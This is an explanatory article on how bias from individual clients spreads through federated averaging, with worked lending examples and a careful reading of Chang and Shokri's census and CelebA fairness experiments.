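# How biased client data enters a federated learning model, and why the server struggles to see it

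## What does a federated server do, and what does it mean for its model to be biased?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model and sends that model back. The records never leave the client. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since typed messages and photographs make good training data but are often too private to collect.

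The usual alternative is pooled training, which means gathering all the records in one place and training a model on them. This is often not feasible in medicine. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation as reasons why much of the field lacks large central datasets, and warns that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in a model's accuracy. A model that helps decide who gets a loan or a treatment may make more errors for people of one sex or race, and the server has no client records it can use to check for this.

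### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps.

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone might count as available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. Those clients download the global model, meaning the current values of the shared parameters (the numbers that fix the model's predictions), together with a training program.
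3. Each client runs the program on its own data. The change this makes to the parameters is the client's update.
4. The server combines the updates, a step known as aggregation. It may drop slow clients once enough others have reported, and under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it sees only the sum of the updates.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from there.

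The local training in step 3 is ordinary gradient descent. The client splits its records into batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the parameters $w$ in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error) and $\eta$ sets the step size. The client may go through all its records several times before it sends its result to the server.

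For step 4 the standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ numbers the rounds and $K$ is the number of clients taking part. Client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$, trains on its $n_k$ records and ends with the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The total number of records across these clients is $n$, so each client counts in proportion to how much data it holds. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, averaging the clients' finished models gives the same answer as adding their average update to the old model:

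$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. A bank with 900 records moves it to 0.60, and a bank with 100 records moves it to 0.10. The new global value, weighted by record count, is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55. The value rose even though the small bank's change was four times as large as the big bank's and in the opposite direction.

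If every client takes a single training step using all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one step on the pooled data. This generally stops being true when clients take many local steps, and for neural networks the average of two good models can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. The average of the two models was poor when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since every client in a round begins from the same global model.

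### Institutions and phones

These five steps apply to two different settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions, typically between 2 and 100 of them according to Avent and colleagues. The server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, potentially billions of them. A round might use 50 to 5,000 devices and a full training run 500 to 10,000 rounds, but any one phone will probably take part only once, and the server cannot identify it. A server that coordinates hospitals could therefore, in principle, compare what a hospital sent this week with what it sent last week, while a server that coordinates phones mostly has no such history.

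The best-known federated learning systems in daily use run on phones, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues name Google, Apple and Meta as companies that run such systems. One example is Google's Gboard keyboard, where federated learning is on by default and runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use, according to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*.

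Many current projects among institutions are pilots. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes an alliance of four US centres with eight test projects. One is a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. The researchers will choose a model structure using Fred Hutch's data, then send the model to the other centres. Each participating centre trains on roughly 70% of its de-identified data and keeps the rest for testing. Dana-Farber, another member, says the alliance has combined data on over a million patients. In finance, Swift (2025), which runs the messaging network between banks, tested fraud detection with 13 institutions. The federated model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, though all ten million transactions were artificial. Swift planned to use real transactions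 in a second phase.

### Three fairness gaps

"Bias" here means that a model treats groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, differently. The fairness gap is the size of that difference, and a gap of zero means equal treatment by the chosen measure. The choice of measure matters because people disagree about what equal treatment is.

Take an invented lender whose model has judged 100 applicants from each of two groups.

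| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 28 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 12 | 6 |
| All approvals | 60 | 34 |

Write $f(X)=+$ for a favourable prediction about a person with features $X$, $A$ for the person's group and $Y$ for the true label, in this case whether the person would repay. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, define the demographic parity gap as

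$$\max_{a,a'} \left|\Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a) - \Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a')\right|$$

That is the difference in approval rates between the two groups furthest apart. With only two groups it is 60/100 − 34/100 = 0.26.

The equal opportunity gap uses the same formula but also conditions both probabilities on $Y=+$, so that it counts only people who merit the favourable prediction. The model approves 48 of the 60 good borrowers in group A and 28 of the 40 in group B, so the gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

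The equalized odds gap is the largest difference we find when we make this comparison separately for each true label. Among people who would repay, the difference is the 0.10 just computed. Among those who would default, it is 12/40 − 6/60 = 0.20, so the equalized odds gap is 0.20. This gap can never be smaller than the equal opportunity gap, because the equal opportunity gap is one of the differences we compare.

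The same decisions produce gaps of 0.26, 0.10 and 0.20, and a better model may not close all of them. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 60 applicants in one group and the 40 in the other who would repay. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would both be zero, but its demographic parity gap would still be 0.20. Whether that remaining gap is a problem depends on what one thinks causes the difference in repayment.

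Equal opportunity and equalized odds assume the true label is known, but in practice someone has to record it, and that record can be biased. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If it uses past loan officers' decisions as labels instead, a model that reproduces those decisions perfectly has a gap of zero on both measures, however unfair the officers were. The demographic parity gap does not depend on labels, so it would still show the difference in approval rates between groups.

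### Other things that go by the name of bias

Much of the federated learning literature uses "fairness" differently, to mean that the global model works equally well for every client. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) calls this contribution fairness and observes that the few earlier papers on fairness in federated learning dealt only with this kind. A model can have either kind of fairness without the other. It might be 90% accurate at every hospital in a network but miss the same disease more often in women at all of them. It might also do badly at one hospital with an unusual scanner while treating men and women there alike.

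The three gaps suit lenders and hospitals better than phone apps. The operator of a keyboard app often does not know its users' sex or race, and a next-word prediction is not a favourable outcome as a loan is. Avent and colleagues suggest that fairness in such cases might mean equal access to a model that works. On phones, equal performance across clients may be the only kind of fairness anyone can check.

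In a third sense, used by statisticians, an estimate is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Let $f(w)$ be the model's average loss over all clients' records, and let $g$ be the gradient that the server assembles from a random selection of clients, each taking one step. McMahan and colleagues note that $\mathbb{E}[g] = \nabla f(w)$, so on average the server moves in the direction that pooled training would have taken. The procedure is unbiased in this statistical sense, but if the records contain decades of refusals to women, it will still learn to refuse women.

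If records were assigned to clients at random, client $k$'s average loss $F_k(w)$ would equal $f(w)$ in expectation. When that condition fails, the data are heterogeneous, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Real clients' data are nearly always heterogeneous; a phone, for example, holds one person's typing. Abay and colleagues imagine a bank that trains a loan model across its branches, one near a women's college and another among luxury apartments. Their data can be heterogeneous even if neither branch is biased. The first may treat its few male applicants impeccably, and its data would still look nothing like the bank's as a whole.

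### How a client's data comes to be biased

Past discrimination enters through the labels. Benmalek and Seddiki (2024), in *Bias in Federated Learning*, give the example of people judging and labelling minority groups differently. A model then learns those labels as if they were correct. Bias can also arise without anyone judging other people. Avent and colleagues point to apps whose design suits some users badly. The app logs those users' workarounds, and a model trained on the logs learns the workarounds instead of what the users wanted.

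Groups can also be missing or nearly missing from the training data. A model that sees few examples from a group gives that group little weight in training and tends to predict worse for it. In federated learning this can happen even when every client's own records are sound, because the server's rules determine whose records count. People who own no suitable device contribute nothing. If the server keeps whichever results arrive first, newer and faster phones will dominate, and their owners are likely to be richer. The factor $n_k/n$ in FedAvg gives heavy users more weight. Charging times also affect who takes part. McMahan and colleagues remarked in 2016 that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. A night-shift worker's phone may connect when few others do, in which case Avent and colleagues expect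 the combined update to give it too much weight.

Client data can also suffer from faulty measurement, as when a camera has low resolution, a user taps "not relevant" by accident, or a bug in the data-preparation software inverts every image. These faults produce bias against a group only if they affect groups unevenly, as they would if the clinic with the worst scanner served most of the region's minority patients. Institutions can clean their data before training, but Avent and colleagues consider such cleaning unlikely on phones. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) recommends checking sensors and format converters at each site. It also acknowledges that, unlike in pooled training, nobody can compare one client's records with another's to see which look wrong.

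Finally, a client may deliberately train on false records, which is called data poisoning. It can also leave its records alone and tamper with its update directly. In fairness poisoning, a client uses either method to widen the global model's fairness gap while keeping its accuracy.

### One client's people or everyone's

A fairness gap depends on both the model and the population on which it is measured. Chang and Shokri write it as $\Delta(\theta, \mathcal{D})$, where $\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the population's distribution. They criticize earlier federated studies for taking $\mathcal{D}$ to be the combined population of all clients, when people are affected by the model's decisions at one particular client. A hospital's patients have reason to care about the gap at that hospital, while a regulator may care more about the gap across the country.

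A model's demographic parity gap at one branch can differ a good deal from its gap across the whole bank, and can even favour the other group. Suppose the invented lender uses its model at a branch where 20 of 100 applicants from group A would repay, and 80 of 100 from group B. As in the table, the model approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad borrowers in group A, and 70% and 10% in group B. The branch then approves 40 applicants from group A and 58 from group B, a gap of 0.18 in favour of group B. Across the whole bank, the same model favours group A by 0.26. Averaging the branches' gaps would not in general give the bank-wide figure.

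## How does averaging carry one client's bias into everyone's model?

A lending model with one adjustable parameter is enough to show what averaging does. The parameter is the weight $w$ that the model puts on an applicant's sex. The model adds $w$ to a man's score but not to a woman's, so at $w=0$ two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score. This example leaves out a lot. Women could still get fewer loans at $w=0$ if their recorded incomes are lower, and, as Chang and Shokri note, a model without access to race may still rely on a postcode that correlates with it.

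Three banks with equal numbers of records train this model together. Trained alone, the first two would each end up at $w=0$, and the third, whose past loan officers favoured men, would end up at 0.9. Suppose each bank trains until it reaches its own best value and then sends the result to the server. The server averages 0, 0 and 0.9 to get 0.3. In the next round all three start from 0.3 and return to 0, 0 and 0.9, so the average is again 0.3. The third bank's model now has a third of the bias it would have had alone, but women who apply at the other two banks face a penalty that neither bank's own model would have imposed.

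Pooled training would also give 0.3 here if each bank's records constrain the weight equally tightly. Otherwise, FedAvg and pooled training can give different values, and the algorithm itself is then a source of bias.

### How local training shifts the result

To see this, give client $k$ the loss

$$F_k(w) = \frac{a_k}{2}(w-b_k)^2$$

The client's local optimum, $b_k$, is the value it would reach by training alone. The curvature $a_k$ measures how fast the loss rises as $w$ moves away from $b_k$. A low curvature means the client's records contain little evidence about the right weight. In a linear model fitted by least squares, for example, the curvature is the variance of the sex variable among the client's applicants, which is 0.25 at a bank where half the applicants are women and about 0.025 at a bank where 2.6% are.

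The slope of the loss is $a_k(w-b_k)$, so one training step of size $s$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - s\,a_k(w-b_k)$$

Subtracting $b_k$ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance to the local optimum by $1-s a_k$. After $E$ steps from the global value $w_t$, the client has

$$w_{t+1}^k = b_k + (1-s a_k)^E (w_t-b_k)$$

Its update is therefore $c_k(b_k-w_t)$, where $c_k = 1-(1-s a_k)^E$ is the fraction of the distance that the client has covered. The server weights the updates by the clients' shares of the data, $p_k$, and adds them to the old value:

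$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k c_k (b_k - w_t)$$

If $s a_k$ lies between 0 and 1 for every client, the rounds converge to the point where this sum is zero:

$$w_\infty = \frac{\sum_k p_k c_k b_k}{\sum_k p_k c_k}$$

Pooled training minimises $\sum_k p_k F_k(w)$ and gives the same expression, with $a_k$ in place of $c_k$. With one local step, $c_k = s a_k$, so $s$ cancels and the two results agree. As $E$ grows, every $c_k$ approaches 1 and the curvatures stop affecting the result. FedAvg then ends at the plain average of the local optima, even if some of them rest on little evidence.

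Now give the first two banks a curvature of 1, give the biased bank 0.1, and set $s=0.5$.

| Local steps $E$ | Distance covered, banks 1 and 2 | Distance covered, bank 3 | Final weight on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.043 |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 0.151 |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 0.284 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.300 |

Pooled training would give 0.043, but ten local steps on the same records give three and a half times as much. The first two banks get close to their optimum within a few steps and then hardly move, while the third is still moving towards 0.9, so most of the extra local training adds to the third bank's influence.

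These numbers are invented, and local training can also reduce the bias. If the biased bank has a curvature of 1 and the other two have 0.1, pooled training gives 0.75, ten local steps give 0.50, and the limit is again 0.30. Local training adds bias when the biased client has the weakest evidence about the group, as a bank with very few female applicants might.

Low curvature can also give a client less influence than it should have. With one local step, the third bank holds a third of the records but supplies less than 5% of the total weight in the formula. That seems right if its records are uninformative, but less so if they are noisy because its customers face more risk. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) studies a similar case, in which renewable-energy producers jointly train an index that determines insurance payouts. It finds that standard FedAvg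 systematically underweights the preferences of producers exposed to volatile weather, who most need the cover.

### Client drift and objective inconsistency

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) uses the term client drift for the movement of each client's model towards that client's own optimum during local training. The paper shows that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step, so it does not come from random sampling.

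Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, worked out where drift takes the model when losses are quadratic, as they are in the bank example. Each round of FedAvg is, on average, a single gradient step on a different loss function, which they call the surrogate loss. In one of their examples, two clients have optima at 1 and 1/2, and the pooled optimum is 2/3. With a step size of 0.5, FedAvg ends at 2/3 after one local step per round and approaches 3/4 as the number of local steps grows. The server can use a more sophisticated method to apply the averaged update, but Charles and Konečný find that this mainly changes how fast the model reaches the surrogate's optimum. For the model to reach the pooled optimum, the clients have to shrink their own step size over time.

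Losses in practice are rarely quadratic. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, cover a wider class, smooth losses with a single minimum (strongly convex ones). With $K$ equally weighted clients and one parameter, their result is

$$w_\infty - w^* \approx \frac{s(E-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k-\bar a}{\bar a}\,g_k$$

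where $w^*$ is the pooled optimum, $\bar a$ is the average curvature and $g_k$ is the slope of client $k$'s loss at $w^*$. The approximation is good when $sE$ is small. For the three banks with $s=0.01$ and $E=10$, it predicts an excess weight of 0.0017, which is also the exact answer to that precision.

Because the sum contains a product, it is zero if all clients have the same curvature or if the pooled optimum is also optimal for each client. In either case, extra local steps do no harm. Heterogeneous data therefore do not by themselves make FedAvg more biased than pooled training. Mangold and colleagues also identify a second error, which comes from training on random batches and can appear even when all clients have identical data. The theorem does not cover neural networks because their losses have many minima.

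So far every client has taken the same number of local steps, but in practice clients with more data or faster machines often take more. Wang, Liu and colleagues show in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) that FedAvg then minimises an average of the clients' losses with different weights from the intended ones. They call this objective inconsistency. If client $k$ takes $E_k$ steps, its weight in that average is proportional to $p_kE_k$.

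Unlike the error in the table, this one does not vanish as the step size $s$ shrinks. For small steps, $c_k$ is approximately $sE_ka_k$. If all clients take the same number of steps, $s$ and $E$ cancel in the formula for $w_\infty$, which then gives the pooled optimum. If the numbers differ, $s$ still cancels but the $E_k$ remain. This also explains why the papers appear to disagree. Wang and colleagues list equal numbers of steps as a case without inconsistency, but their theorem uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. Charles and Konečný hold the step size fixed and find a gap even when the numbers are equal.

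### What the corrections restore

Wang and colleagues propose FedNova, in which the server averages each client's progress per step instead of its total progress. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided very unevenly among 16 clients. Each client made two passes through its data per round, which took between 16 and 408 steps. With ordinary gradient descent on the clients, FedAvg reached a test accuracy of 60.7% and FedNova reached 66.3%.

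SCAFFOLD, the method that gave Karimireddy and colleagues' paper its name, corrects each local step instead. A client subtracts an estimate of its own usual gradient and adds an estimate of the average gradient across clients. In the bank example, client $k$'s gradient at the pooled optimum is $a_k(w^*-b_k)$, and the average across clients is zero there. With perfect estimates, the corrected gradient is

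$$a_k(w-b_k) - a_k(w^*-b_k) = a_k(w-w^*)$$

Every bank's local training now leads to $w^*$, however many steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) gives the same ideal correction for general losses. The correction requires extra communication, and each client has to store its estimate between rounds. These requirements are reasonable for hospitals but not for phones that take part only once.

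Both methods are designed to recover the result of pooled training. For the banks, that result is 0.043 when the biased bank has low curvature and 0.3 when all three have the same curvature. Neither method treats the third bank's loan decisions as less valid than the others'. This is consistent with Chang and Shokri's finding, on census data, that fairness gaps followed a similar pattern under FedNova, SCAFFOLD and FedAvg.

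Agreement among clients does not show that a model is fair. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) points out that a measure of the spread between clients can be zero even when all their updates share the same bias.

### Large clients

With equal curvatures, the final weight on sex is the average of the local optima, weighted by each client's share of the records. The final weight is 0.72 if the biased bank holds 80% of the records and 0.09 if it holds 10%. A server that counted the three banks equally would get 0.3 in both cases.

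The right weighting depends on whose interests the average should represent. Sun and Tao note that weights proportional to dataset size give each example equal influence, while uniform weights give each client equal influence. Uniform weights would protect the customers of two small banks from a large biased one, but they would also let a tiny biased bank affect as many people as a large one can. Much of the theoretical work on client participation assumes uniform weights, so "bias" in those papers often means a departure from the equally weighted average.

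A client's size can also count twice, once in its averaging weight and once in the number of steps it takes. In McMahan and colleagues' original version of FedAvg, each client makes a fixed number of passes through its data, so a client with more records takes more steps. With batches of ten and one pass per round, the two banks with 900 and 100 records take 90 and 10 steps. If the steps are small and the curvatures equal, the ratio of their influence is 0.9 × 90 to 0.1 × 10, or 81 to 1, although the ratio of their records is only 9 to 1. The ratio of influence falls back towards 9 to 1 if both banks train long enough to reach their own optima. At 81 to 1, a small client's bias nearly disappears, but so does any sound evidence it holds, such as a small clinic's data on patients whom the big hospitals rarely see.

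### Clients that are missing

In the earlier example of three equal banks with equal curvatures, the biased bank gains influence if it takes part in every round while each honest bank independently takes part in half of them. The server averages only the updates it receives. The biased bank is alone in a quarter of rounds, joined by one honest bank in half, and joined by both in a quarter. Its average influence is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.58, and the expected weight on sex settles at 0.525 instead of 0.3, even though no bank's records have changed.

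*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with two clients whose optima are 0 and 100. The intended answer is 50, but FedAvg's expected result is far from it under most combinations of availability. If one client is available 90% of the time and the other 30%, and the server averages those present, the result is about 21 or 79, depending on which client is available more often.

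Availability also changes with the time of day. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients that learned to read photographed house numbers. All clients had the same chance of being available, and that chance rose and fell in a regular cycle. When the swings became larger, training and test accuracy both fell by more than 10%. However, the formula behind the cycle also lowers average availability from 9% to 5%, so some of the loss may come from having fewer clients per round rather than from the larger swings.

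In another experiment, *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) kept the number of clients at ten per round and varied how unevenly the server picked them. As the selection became more skewed, FedAvg with size weights did worse compared with an alternative rule that does not need to know the participation probabilities. This result fits the bank arithmetic better because the number of participants stayed the same. These experiments measured model performance, not fairness gaps. Uneven participation produces bias against a group only if the missing clients differ from the others in whom they serve or how they treat those people.

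If the server knows that client $k$ takes part with probability $\pi_k$, it can divide that client's update by $\pi_k$. An honest bank that takes part half the time then counts double in the rounds it joins, which returns the expected result to 0.3 but makes results vary more between rounds. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) changes how clients are selected instead of reweighting their updates. The server estimates each client's long-term availability and, among the clients available in a given round, favors those that are rarely available and have missed many rounds.

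These remedies suit institutions better than phones. A server that cannot recognise a returning phone cannot estimate how often that phone takes part. The server may also have little control over selection, because phones in many practical systems start their own participation, as Charles and Konečný explain. Charles and Konečný describe a next-word model that trained for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 clients in each, so at most 1.5 million phones took part, at a time when the Gboard keyboard app had over a billion installs.

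Xiang and colleagues propose FedSWE, a method that does not need the probabilities. Clients that return after an absence make up for the computation they missed, and the server smooths the global updates over several rounds. But each client must be available some of the time. Reweighting cannot recover the data of people who never take part, because their $\pi_k$ is zero.

### Clients that are late

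In asynchronous training, the server changes the global model as soon as any client's update arrives. This is meant to avoid wasting time waiting for slow clients or losing their data by dropping them. But fast clients then send more updates than slow ones. If the biased bank sends three small updates for every one from each honest bank, it supplies three-fifths of all updates, and the weight on sex settles near 0.54.

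*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) separates this imbalance from a second problem, staleness. By the time a slow client finishes, faster clients have changed the global model, so the slow client's gradient was computed on an old version. In their analysis, the two problems make each other worse when clients' data differ. The fast clients pull the model towards their own data, and the longer a slow client takes, the further the model has moved before its gradient arrives.

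ACE corrects for differences in client speed by having the server keep the latest gradient from every client. When a new gradient arrives, the server replaces that client's old one and averages all the stored gradients. Each client then counts once, however fast it is, and if clients take a single local step per update, the imbalance term in the paper's analysis drops to zero. The stored gradients can still be stale, though. If a client drops out for good, its last gradient stays in the average and keeps pushing the model in a direction that may no longer make sense.

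Chang and colleagues therefore add a variant that ignores gradients older than a set limit. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients over 500 server updates, with up to 70% of clients dropping out halfway through. Limits between 10 and 50 server updates worked well. A limit of one brought the imbalance back, and a limit of 100 or more let in too many stale gradients. The method also weakens privacy, because the server handles gradients one at a time, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

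### Why the bias returns every round

The honest banks reduce the bias each time they train, but averaging can restore it. If the three equal banks from earlier all have curvature 1 and take three local steps with a step size of 0.5, each covers 87.5% of the distance to its own optimum. Starting from the global value of 0.3, each honest bank lowers the weight to 0.0375, while the biased bank raises it to 0.825. The average is again 0.3, so the next round starts from the same value.

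If the biased bank skips one round, the global weight falls to 0.0375. One round after the bank returns, the weight rises to 0.267. At least in this simple model, a biased client has little lasting effect unless it keeps taking part, but it can reverse most of the other clients' reduction in the weight in one round. It does this just by training on its own records, although a client that wanted to spread bias deliberately could also enlarge its update.

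Chang and Shokri saw the same opposing effects in a neural network trained on census data. Local training by the least biased client narrowed the fairness gap, and aggregation widened it again. For the most biased client, the effects were reversed. They also estimated each client's influence by removing its update from the average in every round and measuring how the gap changed for the other clients. The harm from the most biased clients accumulated throughout training.

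In the bank example, the three updates at the end of training are −0.2625, −0.2625 and +0.525, which sum to zero. A server that receives only the sum cannot distinguish this round from one in which no bank's training moved the weight.

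## How much bias spreads in practice, and is it more than with pooled data?

The bank example shows that averaging can pass bias from one client to the others, but its numbers are invented. Chang and Shokri measured the effect on real records in a paper for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. They claim in the abstract that a few biased clients can spread their bias to all the others, and that clients end up with more bias than they would from a single model trained on all their data.

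Other researchers now repeat the second claim as a general fact. For example, *AFed* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that federated learning is more susceptible to unfairness than centralized training. Chang and Shokri's own results support this on some tasks and contradict it on others.

### Fifty-one clients with census records

Most of the experiments use US census data. Each of the 51 clients holds 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records from one state or Puerto Rico. The clients train a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has public health insurance, with a separate model for each task. All clients hold the same number of records and take part in every round, so differences in client size or availability cannot affect the results.

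Chang and Shokri compared three ways of training a model. In local training, each client trained a model alone. Pooled training used all 51,000 records together. In FedAvg, clients went through their own records once per round. They measured each model's fairness gap on each client's own test records and averaged the 51 results, so the averages describe a typical state, not the whole country.

In this study, each client is a state, and it counts as biased if a model trained on 1,000 of its residents has a wide fairness gap, meaning that the model treats men and women with the same true label differently. Nobody falsified any records, and the income label is based on what a person earns, not on a loan officer's opinion of them. Some of the variation between states must be chance, because 1,000 records is a small sample.

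A fourth task is to predict whether the person in a photograph is young, using CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In the main version of this experiment, Chang and Shokri assigned the photographs to clients at random.

The table gives the average equalized odds gap over five runs.

| Task and groups | Local | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
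| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Joining the federation made the models more accurate on every task. On the income task, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, close to the 78.7% reached with pooled training. The effect on fairness varied much more.

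### Where federated training did worse than pooled training

For income, the gap between the sexes is 35% wider with federated training than with local training. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.007 for both, so the difference is very unlikely to come from random variation between training runs. Federated training widens the gap by 0.052 over local training, but pooling the data also widens it, by 0.031. The federated gap is therefore 0.021 wider than the pooled one.

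That remainder is uncertain because the pooled gap had a standard deviation of 0.030 across the five runs, which is larger than the remainder itself. The demographic parity gap is clearer evidence. It was 0.203 with pooled training (standard deviation 0.008) and 0.217 with federated training (standard deviation 0.005). The equalized odds differences for income by race and for the photographs also exceed the spread between runs. Federated training does seem to produce more bias than pooled training on these tasks, but the figure for income by sex is weak evidence of this.

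On the health insurance and employment tasks, federated and pooled training both narrowed the gap for sex and race, and the federated gap was equal to or slightly smaller than the pooled one. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that joining a federation makes models fairer.

The difference between tasks fits the earlier account of client drift. Chang and Shokri report that the mix of groups varies more between states in the income data than in the other two datasets, and averaging does less harm when clients resemble each other. However, the comparison is not quite like for like, because they used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001 for pooled training on health insurance and employment, and 0.1 for everything else on the census data.

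The smallest gaps may also be mostly noise. If one state's test data included 350 men and 350 women with public insurance, and a perfectly fair model predicted insurance for 40% of each group on average, sampling alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.03. That is roughly the size of all three health insurance gaps by sex. The race gaps can also be noisy, because Chang and Shokri used nine racial groups and measured the difference between the two furthest apart. In many states, some of those groups will have only a handful of people among 2,000 test records, so a few predictions can change the gap substantially.

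The result for the photographs is harder to explain. They were assigned to clients at random, so clients' data should differ in bias only by chance, leaving little client-specific bias to spread. Yet the federated gap exceeds the pooled one by 0.042, the largest such difference in the table. The federated model was also more accurate, at 86.3% against 85.2%, so worse overall performance does not explain the larger gap. The cause might be error from training on random batches, which can appear even when all clients hold identical data. Whatever the cause, a larger gap than in pooled training does not by itself show that biased clients influenced the others.

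Some of the excess bias on income could also come from a difference in training length. One pass through the 51,000 pooled census records takes about 1,600 consecutive batches. In a federated round, each client processes only 32 batches, in parallel with the other clients. If both procedures ran for 200 passes, as the paper's settings suggest, the pooled model took about 50 times as many consecutive steps. However, federated training seems to have stopped improving on one relevant measure well before it ended, as described below.

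### Who gains and who loses

Individual clients differed widely from the averages. When the task was predicting income and bias was measured by sex, nearly every client got a more accurate model by joining, but most got a more biased one. Chang and Shokri define a client's fairness benefit as its local gap minus its federated gap, and find that this benefit correlates strongly with the local gap. Clients with a wide local gap tended to gain fairness by joining, while those with a narrow one tended to lose it.

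Averaging would produce this pattern, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the benefit is itself calculated from the local gap, as the local gap minus the federated gap. If the clients' local and federated gaps were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between local gap and benefit would still be about 0.71. A state whose local gap was wide by chance would also appear to benefit, since the federated model would be unlikely to have such a wide gap there too.

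Their measure of influence, which leaves one client's update out of the average, avoids this problem. The influence of client $i$ on client $j$ is

$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, \mathcal{D}_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, \mathcal{D}_j)\right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the model without client $i$'s update, and $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the population of client $j$. A negative value means client $i$ made the model less fair for client $j$, because the gap narrows when client $i$'s update is left out. Clients with wide local gaps tended to have a negative influence on the others, and those with narrow gaps a positive one. This is the paper's best evidence that bias spreads between clients.

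The calculation does not measure how much fairer the final model would be if a biased client had never joined, because it removes a client's update from one round at a time and restores it before the next. Adding up these one-round effects is different from retraining without the client. In the bank example, the honest banks undid most of a biased client's effect as soon as it skipped a round, so the sum could overstate the lasting harm. The sum could also understate the harm if the effects build on each other. Retraining with one state left out would measure the difference directly.

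The researchers also varied how the photographs were distributed. In one version, they split the photographs of women labelled "not young", the smallest subgroup, 8 to 2 between two halves of the clients. In another, a single client held half of these photographs. Under these uneven splits, the more biased clients again tended to gain and the less biased ones to lose. This fits the census result, but the correlation again uses the local gap twice.

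### The weights on sex

The income model receives a person's sex as an input, so Chang and Shokri could look for bias by measuring how sex affected its predictions. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction by comparing a person's record with a reference record. Here, the reference record had the opposite sex and the test data's average values for the other inputs. Being male raised the model's prediction of high income, and being female lowered it. The other inputs contributed about equally for men and women.

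For the most biased client, the federated model relied on sex less than the client's local model did, but more than the pooled model did. This reliance fell during pooled training but hardly changed after the first 100 rounds of federated training, so extra rounds alone might not have closed the difference.

In the network's first layer, 104 weights apply directly to sex, about 6% of the network's 1,792 parameters. During local training, the most biased clients made these weights larger relative to the rest of the layer, and the least biased clients made them smaller. Averaging then passed the larger weights to every client. This is the same process as in the bank example, where a single number $w$ stood for the effect of sex.

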